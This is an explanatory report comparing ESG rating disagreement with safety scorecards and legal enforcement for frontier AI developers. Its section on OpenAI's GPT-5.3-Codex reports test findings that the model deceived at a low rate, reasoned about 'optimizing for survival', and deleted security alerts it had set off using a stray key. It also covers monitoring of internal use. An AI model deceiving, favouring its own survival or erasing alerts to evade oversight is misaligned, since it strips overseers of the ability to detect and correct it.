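Berg and colleagues compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They put the correlation for credit ratings at 0.99. A company in Sustainalytics' top 10 percent could score below average with another rater.

Agreement was lowest on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30. Raters disagreed even about facts that anyone can look up, such as whether the same person is both chairman and chief executive, where the correlation was only 0.59. On lobbying, two raters' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that one scored highly tended to score poorly with the other.

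Raters can disagree because they cover different attributes (scope), use different indicators for the same attribute (measurement) or give attributes different importance (weight). To separate these sources, Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 of the raters' indicators into 64 categories, such as water or product safety, and estimated how heavily each rater weighted each category. For each pair of raters, they counted differences from categories that only one rater covered as scope. They then recalculated both scores on the shared categories with a single set of weights, so that any remaining gap had to come from measurement. They attributed the rest of the disagreement to weight.

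For example, the first rater judges Company B's labour practices by staff turnover, scores them at 65 and gives the company 56 overall. A second rater counts labour lawsuits instead, scores labour practices at 90, puts 70 percent of the weight on them and gives the company 78 overall. Both score its emissions at 50. If the common weights are 45 percent for emissions and 55 percent for labour, differences in measurement account for 0.55 × (90 − 65) = 13.75 of the 22 points between the overall ratings. The other 8.25 points come from differences in weight. Scope contributes nothing because both raters cover the same two attributes.

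| Raters compared | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 pairs, average | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| The ten pairs without MSCI, average | 23% | 67% | 10% |
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Moody's and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |

MSCI raises the average for scope because it is the only one that explicitly scores how much each issue matters to a particular company. KLD and MSCI had the same owner by 2014 and probably used similar data, so they differed mostly in what they covered.

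Weights can reverse the order of two companies, as they did in the example, only when each company is ahead on something. A company that beats another on both emissions and labour stays ahead whatever the weights are. The example is therefore consistent with the small share for weight.

The exact split between scope, measurement and weight depends on how broad the categories are. "Supply chain" contains 21 indicators from Sustainalytics alone. If two raters look at different parts of a supply chain, their disagreement is counted as measurement, although it could equally be called scope. Berg and colleagues write that if only identical indicators counted as a shared category, all the disagreement would be about scope. With another statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight remained a minor factor, so raters would still disagree widely if they all adopted the same weights.

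Some of the measurement gap reflects a "rater effect", in which a rater that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others. This effect explains about 15 percent of the variation in category scores. Analysts may specialise in companies rather than topics and let their general impression of a company influence its score in every category. Penalties for unanswered questions could have the same effect, since a company that ignores one question probably ignores several.

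### Why more disclosure brings more disagreement

Christensen and colleagues found that ESG raters disagree more about companies that disclose more. They took scores from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters for 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, put them all on a scale of 0 to 100, and measured how far apart the raters were on each company each year. The standard deviation of a company's scores averaged 12.3 points. When a company's disclosure rose by one standard deviation, disagreement rose by about 1.4 points, or 11 percent. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, split less often over companies with clearer reports.

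Christensen and colleagues suggest that raters agree when a company does not disclose, because they fill the gap with similar rules of thumb. If most of an industry reports its injuries and one company does not, raters assume the worst. If hardly anyone reports, they give the company the industry average. Once a company publishes an injury rate, each rater has to decide whether the rate is good. If the company also reports deaths and lost workdays, raters can choose different figures to judge it by. After the software company Workday expanded its sustainability report from 54 to 98 pages, Thomson Reuters raised its environmental score, MSCI lowered its own and Sustainalytics made no change.

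On this account, agreement among raters about companies that don't disclose is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because raters who all assign the industry average are making the same guess, which may be wrong.

Companies choose how much to disclose, so something else could drive both disclosure and disagreement between raters. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. Disagreement rose for the affected companies after the rules arrived, with no sign of a rise the year before. They advise caution about this test because many of the observations come from a few countries, and some mandates, such as Greece's, were followed by very little disclosure.

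Their data also could not show whether raters chose different figures or judged the same figures differently. Environmental and social disclosures drove the result, while governance disclosures had little effect. Christensen and colleagues say this is because investors have largely agreed on what good governance looks like. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Berg and colleagues' finding that raters agree least about governance. Perhaps raters already had most of the governance facts from other sources, so extra disclosure gave them little new to disagree about.

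In a later summary of their work, Christensen and colleagues report that raters disagree less about policies than about outcomes. They worry that this could encourage raters to focus on policies, which would put little pressure on companies, since adopting a diversity policy costs a company much less than changing whom it hires. ESG measurement has mostly covered activities rather than outcomes anyway, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ESG*.

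Disagreement among raters also weakens the pressure ratings can put on a company. If managers spend $5m on safer machinery and only one of three raters notices, investors who use the other two will see no improvement in the company's rating. Christensen and colleagues found that companies with more disputed ratings were less likely to raise money from outside, which could mean investors treat the disagreement itself as a risk.

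### Whether poorly rated companies clean up

In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied what companies did after receiving environmental ratings intended for socially responsible investors. They expected a poor rating to prompt more improvement than a good one, especially where improvement was cheap or the company had more to gain from it. Companies with poor ratings did improve their environmental performance more than others.

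Chance could produce some of this through regression to the mean. For example, if companies each release an average of 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, with normally distributed random variation and a standard deviation of 20 tonnes, a rater might give a poor grade to every company above 120 tonnes. Those companies would average about 130 tonnes in the year of the rating and 100 the year after, a fall of 23 percent, even if none of them did anything to reduce pollution.

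Chatterji and Toffel had some protection against this problem because the rater began covering companies it had not rated before. But among the newly rated companies, a poor rating still depended on the company's own record, so a convincing comparison needs unrated companies that had equally bad years.

*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) found that companies did worse after a favourable rating from KLD in the early 1990s. Managers may have relaxed once they had a good grade. However, regression to the mean would also make good performers get worse and bad performers get better, so the two studies support each other less than they seem to. If well-rated companies slip, poorly rated ones will also "improve more than others" even if they improve only a little.

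Another possibility is that dirty companies have more cheap ways to clean up. A plant that has never fixed its leaking valves can cut emissions quickly by fixing them, and might have done so that year anyway to save materials. Even if the rating did prompt the repair, a rating may not be enough to make a company replace an entire production line.

Sharkey and Bromley compared the toxic emissions of companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 with those of companies that remained unrated. Being rated had an effect regardless of the rating, according to Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*. This makes regression to the mean a less likely explanation, since the newly rated companies had not all just had a bad year. It also suggests that the grade matters less than Chatterji and Toffel's results imply, and that companies may respond mainly to knowing that they are being rated.

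### The raters come under regulation

Regulators had complained about ESG ratings for years. In 2019 Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, said that the ratings varied so much, and gave such "bizarre results", that it was difficult to see how they could guide investors.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) requires raters established in the EU to obtain authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which also supervises them. They must disclose their methods and sources of information, and the rules are meant to prevent conflicts of interest, as A&O Shearman's *EU Regulation on environmental, social and governance rating activities published* (2024) explains. The regulation took effect in January 2025, but its duties have applied only since 2 July 2026, so it is too early to tell whether ratings have improved.

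Charging investors removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. Moody's and S&P both bought ESG raters in 2019, and a harsh ESG score could annoy a company that pays the same group for its credit rating. Sustainalytics sells advisory services as well as ratings, and MSCI uses its ESG data to build stock market indices. Berg and colleagues leave it to future research to establish whether ESG raters have reasons to adjust their scores.

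The duty to disclose methods will help most if it covers individual indicators. Berg and colleagues could already reproduce between 79 and 99 percent of the variation in each rater's scores from its category data, so specialists who have the data would learn little from published weights. An explanation of how a rater arrived at 65 for labour practices would be more useful, because most of the disagreement between raters comes from how they measure such things. The regulation in effect applies mandated disclosure to the intermediaries, so it too depends on someone reading what is published.

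### Whether all raters should use one method

A common rating method would give companies a clear target. At the moment, a board that ties its chief executive's bonus to one rater's score may find that another rater ignores the improvement. A common method would also let investors compare funds without first studying how each rater works. Disagreement among raters over facts, such as whether a company's chairman is also its chief executive, is hard to defend.

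Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings. They argue that standardisation would entrench an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate and remove the incentive to find a better one. Investors, like patients choosing a hospital, also have different priorities, so they may want ratings with different scopes and weights.

When raters use separate methods, averaging their ratings also cancels out some of their errors. Suppose there were one true level of ESG quality, and each rater measured it equally well with independent errors. If the average correlation between raters were 0.54, a single rating would have a correlation with true quality of √0.54, or about 0.73, and the average of six ratings would have one of about 0.94. If all six raters used the same method, they would share its mistakes, as the credit rating agencies did before 2008,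 and averaging would not remove them. In practice the errors are not fully independent, and there may be no single true level to measure, so 0.94 is too optimistic.

Standardising the companies' reports is easier to defend. Berg (2025), in a later piece also called *Aggregate Confusion*, favours this but warns that regulating how raters interpret the reports could hold back innovation. Berg and colleagues also propose that raters map their data to common categories, so that an investor could replace one rater's weak data on water, for example, with another's.

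Raters disagreed more after disclosure became compulsory, but those mandates were broad and left them without agreed benchmarks for judging what companies published. A narrower mandate could require every company to calculate its injury rate in the same way. Raters could still disagree about whether a given rate is good for a mining company, but they would at least be judging the same figure.

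## Safety scorecards for frontier AI developers

Raters of frontier AI developers have few figures like the injury rates that ESG raters can compare, and they work mostly from two kinds of document that the developers write themselves. A safety framework explains how a developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. A system card comes out with a new model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers began publishing both voluntarily, and several governments now require similar documents. However, some of the most useful reports go only to officials.

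### What the public sees and what only officials see

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m. Each must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must set out the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews these thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident.

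New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 use the same definition and require much the same framework, according to the comparison of laws in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Illinois also requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they complied.

In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a model report, which explains what risks the developer found, what it did about them and why it went ahead. They also keep detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years.

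| Document | Rule | Who receives it | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | The public | Yes, with redactions |
| Report on a new model, often part of the system card | SB 53 | The public | Yes, with redactions |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from models in use inside the company | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| Report of a critical safety incident | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | No, apart from an anonymised annual summary |
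| Model report | EU Code of Practice | AI Office | No, apart from a summary in some cases |
| Detailed records of design, tests and safeguards | EU Code of Practice | AI Office, on request | No |

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full text for five years. Raters cannot verify the redactions themselves, although California could later check them against the full text.

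Raters would learn a lot from the summaries about internal use, because developers often use a new model in their own research before anyone outside the company can try it. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of nine companies to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. OpenAI said the outside tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

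The state laws also let each developer set its own thresholds, which makes frameworks hard to compare. The toxic release inventory would have been much less useful if each factory had decided how many pounds counted as a release. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, starts at more than 100 deaths or $1bn in damage. Meta's describes catastrophic outcomes without figures. Anthropic has two frameworks. The one it wrote to comply with the new laws uses a figure of 50 deaths, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy reserves "catastrophic" for far worse things, such as threats to human existence.

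### How seven reviewers graded nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for action against catastrophic risks from AI, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since late 2024. The latest, from July 2026, grades five American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three Chinese ones (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) and the French developer Mistral.

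The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using the companies' own documents, news reports, other researchers' tests and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and the other four companies did not. The staff then sent the evidence to seven outside experts, mostly professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance, who volunteered to grade it.

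The indicators fall into six domains. "Risk assessment" covers how a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and "safety frameworks" covers what it has promised to do about them. "Current harms" includes results on safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers whether the company has a credible plan for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The fifth domain covers governance, including whistleblower protection, and the sixth covers how openly the company shares information.

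Reviewers gave each company one letter grade per domain and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades into a domain score, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score. If reviewers weighted all indicators within a domain equally, each of the four on safety frameworks would make up 1/24 of the overall score, or about 4.2 percent, and each of the ten on information sharing would make up 1/60, or about 1.7 percent. Nobody outside the panel knows what weights the reviewers used.

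Some reviewers graded only the domains they knew about. If the strictest of them graded existential safety, all nine companies would look worse in that domain than in the others, even if their work there was just as good. The institute calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain. That may well be true, but the averages alone don't establish it. Comparing companies within a domain is safer, provided the same people graded all of them.

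### What the letters hide

The index converts letters to points in the same way as American universities. The table applies that scale to Anthropic's grades.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
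| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |

The points add up to 15.3, which gives an average of 2.55. The institute reports 2.66.

It probably calculated the overall score from the exact domain averages and rounded each average down to a letter grade for publication. Overall scores seem to be rounded down too, since Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) for a 2.66, which is much closer to a B− (2.7). A published C+ can therefore stand for anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Anthropic's six domain grades are consistent with an overall score between 2.55 and about 2.90.

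The same calculation gives a score that is too low for all nine companies, as one would expect if the institute always rounds down. It also reverses the order of two of them. Alibaba Cloud's letters average 0.68 and Z.ai's average 0.57, but the institute gives Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87.

Rounding can also make a tiny change look important. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026. That took it just below the line for a C+, so its grade dropped to a C, although one passage of the institute's report still gives it a C+. If four people graded a domain and one of them marked OpenAI a full letter lower than before, its overall score would fall by

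1 / (4 × 6) ≈ 0.04,

which is more than the whole decline. The panel had also gained a new member since December. Readers cannot check how much of the change came from one person, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

The larger gaps mean more. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, and Google DeepMind, in third place with 2.01, leads Meta by 0.69.

### SaferAI and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

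SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches risk management, rates only developers' safety frameworks. It checks whether a company looks for risks systematically, turns them into measurable thresholds, has safeguards ready for each threshold, and gives someone the authority to enforce these measures. It last updated its ratings in July 2026.

The second and third of these questions belong together because a good framework pairs warning signs with precautions the company must take when a model shows them. Google DeepMind's framework does this. It calls for one level of security against theft for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and a higher level for a model that could automate the research. However, it describes these abilities in words, which leaves room for argument about whether a model has reached them. xAI's framework sets numerical thresholds for some risks but does not tie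 them to particular safeguards, so a model could cross one without obliging the company to do anything.

SaferAI rates a company on its promises, so watchdogs have to check whether the company keeps them. As with ESG ratings, a good score may reflect a policy that was easy to adopt more than a change in conduct.

The AI Safety Index used SaferAI's indicators for its domain on safety frameworks, and SaferAI supplied much of the evidence, but the index's reviewers did their own scoring. If the two raters agree about a framework, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would provide, because a mistake in the shared evidence could mislead both.

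The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more independent. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main model, including the data and computing power used to build it and what happens after its release. They do not judge whether the model is safe. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, in 2025, according to *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

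Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added questions about training data, usage and monitoring, and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If ten companies still averaged 58 and three newcomers scored 14 each, as xAI did, the overall average would drop to about 48 even though none of the original ten had become more secretive.

| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
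|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Safety practices in general | Published safety frameworks | Disclosure about a company's main model |
| Main evidence | Documents, news, benchmarks and a survey | The frameworks themselves | What companies disclose |
| Who decides the score | Seven outside reviewers, with no fixed weights | SaferAI, on a detailed set of indicators | University researchers, on a detailed set of indicators |

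Both indices rate xAI poorly on disclosure. It scored 14 on transparency, tied with the image company Midjourney for last place, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it a D for information sharing. DeepSeek also did poorly in both. The results differ more at the top. Anthropic got the highest grade for information sharing in the AI Safety Index, a B+, but ranked in the middle of the transparency index, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon.

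Most of that disagreement seems to be about scope, in the sense used for ESG ratings. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for publishing a chatbot's standing instructions and an account of how the model should behave, and Anthropic publishes both. The transparency researchers pay more attention to training data and computing power, and Exame reports that companies are disclosing less about these. IBM, which scored highest for transparency with 95 points, does not appear in the AI Safety Index.

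Reading these documents cannot replace testing the models, which the AI security company Gray Swan does in a tracker described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### Whether the grades have changed anything

The Future of Life Institute publishes the index to create "reputational pressure". Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, described the purpose more gently when the first edition came out in 2024, saying it was not to shame anybody. He is quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that reproduces an *IEEE Spectrum* article. The table combines the grades in that post with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the latest edition.

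| Company | 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
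| DeepSeek | Not rated | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | F (0.33) |

The leading companies' grades rose after 2024, but between the last two editions, scores fell for seven of the eight companies in both, and the average of the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The two indicators the institute added in 2026, on serious incidents and military use, do not explain the fall, because both belong to the domain on current harms, where four companies' grades rose and only two fell. Reviewers may have become stricter as the models became more powerful. If so, a C in 2026 represents better work than a C in 2024.

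Meta is the company most likely to have responded to its grades. It failed in 2024 but ranked fourth by July 2026. In April 2026 it published a much fuller framework, which covers the risk of losing control of a model. But state laws and EU rules also gave Meta a reason to do this, and the institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to risk changed after a leadership reshuffle. Because the grades, the laws and the reshuffle are all plausible causes, and Meta is only one company, it is impossible to tell how much the grades contributed.

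If a company without a safety framework published one after a bad grade, that would be clearer evidence that grades influence companies. In December 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got an F on safety frameworks and Z.ai got a D−. None of the three had published a framework by June 2026.

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Tegmark said the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered it, after almost no interest at first. "It shows that they care," he said. He may know more about those discussions than outsiders do, but he runs the organisation that publishes the index. It would be more convincing if a developer said it had adopted a policy because of its grade.

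Participation has also stopped growing for now. In December 2025, five of eight companies answered the survey, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called a win for transparency. Seven months later, five of nine answered, and xAI, which had answered before, did not. Answering a survey is also a small change. Google DeepMind and Meta used it to share details of their whistleblowing policies, which can earn a company more credit from reviewers without changing how it treats its staff.

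The press brings the grades to a large audience. Kulp's *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (2025) covered the December edition for *Fortune* readers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported the July grades to business software buyers and warned them that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. But there is no evidence that any of these readers responded in a way a developer would notice, such as choosing another supplier or turning down a job.

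### Weaker promises to pause

Several developers had pledged to stop developing or releasing a model if it became dangerous before they had adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges, which is the most important change its index records.

Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would only consider a pause, and its decision would depend partly on what competitors were doing. It can justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve it.

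OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first announce the change, conclude that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI's scored 80 and the other developer's 50, the last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 51. The other conditions might prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

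The developers' position has some logic, because if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, pausing alone may do little for public safety and leave the less careful company in the lead. The reviewers replied that such exceptions encourage a race to the bottom. Each company can point to the others' lower standards, and a promise to pause matters most when competition makes it hard to keep.

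The grades barely reflect this retreat. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between December and July, even though one reviewer thought its change of policy had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta's rose from D+ to C−, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Reviewers credited Anthropic with detailed definitions and regular outside reviews of whether it follows its own procedures, which apparently outweighed the promise it had dropped.

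That may be a fair judgement of the whole document, but it weakens the incentive to keep a costly pledge, because a company can make up for dropping one by improving cheaper parts of its framework. Even a severe penalty in the grade might not have prevented the retreat. A pause could cost a frontier developer billions of dollars in lost sales, and the developer, like the factory facing a $30m clean-up, will not spend more than it expects to lose from bad publicity.

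### Objections to the index

The institute admits that it cannot verify most of what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. Scorecard had the same weakness when it ranked American factories using the factories' own figures. The institute also struggles to tell whether a company that discloses little is doing little. For instance, it does not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

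Reviewers have some evidence from other sources. They marked Meta down on governance for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it, even though its written whistleblowing policy was reasonable. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But reporters and whistleblowers uncover only some of what happens, and the index would be more reliable if auditors checked the developers' claims first.

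Two of the ten indicators on information sharing are harder to defend. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe. If reviewers counted all ten indicators equally, a company with an F on both would score 0.13 points (4 × 2/60) lower than one with an A on both. That would not change the order of the top four, but it could change a letter grade, since Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04.

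The survey indicator is reasonable if it carries limited weight. Willingness to answer questions is part of being open, and the institute shows plainly which companies declined, whereas Leapfrog explained its penalty only in a technical document. Still, declining also hurts a company on the other indicators, because reviewers have less evidence for them.

The indicator based on this statement measures an opinion about policy. A company could take every precaution the reviewers want and still believe that a ban would be unworkable or would favour less careful countries. Removing the indicator would take almost nothing away from the index and make it harder for companies to dismiss their grades as a loyalty test.

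Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to download and modify, because their customers add the safety controls they need. It also argued that open models let outsiders scrutinise the technology instead of trusting a few companies. The objection is reasonable for some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards, since a company can't easily do that once people have their own copies. But it does not excuse Mistral's lack of a safety framework, which it could publish however it releases its models and which it agreed to produce when it signed a set of international commitments. The transparency researchers also found that companies that make their models openly available can still be secretive.

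The last objection is that the Future of Life Institute wants stricter regulation, and bad grades help its case. Its newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* printed the December scorecard next to criticism of a White House order against state AI laws. The institute chose the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI, and one of them, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

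A campaigning rater may still be right, and one funded by developers' fees would have the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency. The institute publishes the evidence it gave its reviewers, so a sceptic can regrade the companies from the same material. Bias against the industry would also tend to lower every company's grade, so it would cast more doubt on the claim that no company deserves better than a C+ than on the finding that Anthropic does more than xAI. The institute could address much of the suspicion by publishing the individual grades without the reviewers' names, so readers could see whether a company's F reflected a consensus or one very harsh judge.

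## Watchdog complaints against AI developers and who acts on them

A good grade for a safety framework means little if the developer ignores the framework. Before 2026, a developer that did so risked little more than embarrassment. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a watchdog that catches one departing from its framework may have found a violation of the law. But the watchdog can't impose a fine itself, so it has to persuade someone with the power to impose one.

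### AI Lab Watch and xAI's coding model

In August 2025 xAI published a safety policy and soon afterwards released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of leading developers, noticed that the release violated the policy. The Information reported the finding the week California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, said it was concerning that xAI was breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly".

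A reader could find the violation in xAI's own documents by comparing what the company had promised with what it had published, without a leak or a test of the model. Even so, no news outlet had reported it until then.

SB 53 could not apply to this release because the law's duties took effect only in January 2026. By then, AI Lab Watch seems to have become inactive. The Future of Life Institute dates the tracker's last update to September 2025, about three months before such a finding could have supported a legal complaint.

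One dormant tracker suggests that monitoring developers' documents is fragile work, though others may still be reading them. A watchdog that publishes its findings for free has no equivalent of the commissions that support financial analysts, and if one person does most of the reading, coverage can end when that person moves on.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but treated it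 as High as a precaution because it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

That rating calls for extra safeguards, including some against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model, according to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's page for software developers. Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and may therefore have violated SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

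| Document or statement | Position on safeguards against misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, as described by Nolan | A model with High cybersecurity capability needs them |
| System card, 5 February | The framework's wording is ambiguous. OpenAI meant that a model needs them when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods |
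| OpenAI's spokesperson, 10 February | GPT-5.3-Codex did not show long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and internal experts agreed. OpenAI is confident that it complied with SB 53 |

OpenAI's reading has some logic. A model that can hack but cannot stay on task for long is less likely to escape or sabotage research than one that can carry out a plan over days. OpenAI also voluntarily pointed out the ambiguity in a note in the system card.

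But in the same note, OpenAI concedes that the framework could seem to require the safeguards for any internal use of a High model, however little autonomy the model has. OpenAI left the correction for a future version and released the model anyway. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 requires little of developers. A developer can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

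### What outsiders could check

Anyone could read the framework and confirm that OpenAI had treated the model as High. The system card also contains strong evidence about whether the disputed safeguards existed. OpenAI had started monitoring its own staff's use of such models five months earlier, but not in real time, so the monitoring could not stop a harmful action. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI's own account makes it hard to argue that the company met the requirement.

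If OpenAI is right about the wording, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which outsiders could not establish. OpenAI itself had no robust test for it and relied on proxies, which measure related abilities. The published results point in both directions:

- In OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for the previous Codex model. OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
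- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis.
- The security company Irregular tested the model on planning and carrying out attacks with many stages. The model solved none of these challenges.

The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

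OpenAI could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. It also could not properly measure long-range autonomy, but it took that lack of evidence as a reason not to add safeguards. A company may reasonably demand different levels of proof for different risks, but OpenAI did not explain why it did so here.

OpenAI also wrote that it had no evidence that the model was inclined to misbehave. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that the model deceived at a low but nonzero rate and sometimes reasoned about "optimizing for survival". In one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, the model found a stray key, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and completed the task. After OpenAI closed that route, the model kept trying similar tricks without success. Because OpenAI had told the model to play the attacker, the test is better evidence of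 its abilities than of how it would behave unprompted.

Outsiders could not see the full internal report on the cybersecurity safeguards or what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had discussed. An investigator with a subpoena could ask for both and find out whether, before the model was ready, OpenAI's staff had understood the framework the way the company now describes it.

OpenAI gave the model a High rating that it might have avoided by insisting on definitive evidence. If a precautionary rating exposes a developer to fines, the next developer has a reason to rate its model just below the threshold. That is a reason to judge the rating and the safeguards together, but it does not justify leniency toward a company that adopts the rating and skips the safeguards.

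### Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53

The Midas Project could not take OpenAI to court under SB 53. According to the law firm Steptoe, only California's attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the law's disclosure and safety duties, up to $1m per violation. The only private parties who can sue are whistleblowers who suffer retaliation or whose employer unlawfully stops them from reporting.

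For the smallest developer subject to the framework rules, with revenue of just over $500m, a $1m fine is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Suppose that waiting for the safeguards would cost a developer $20m in lost sales, and that it puts the chance of a penalty at 10 percent. The expected fine for one violation is

0.1 × $1m = $100,000.

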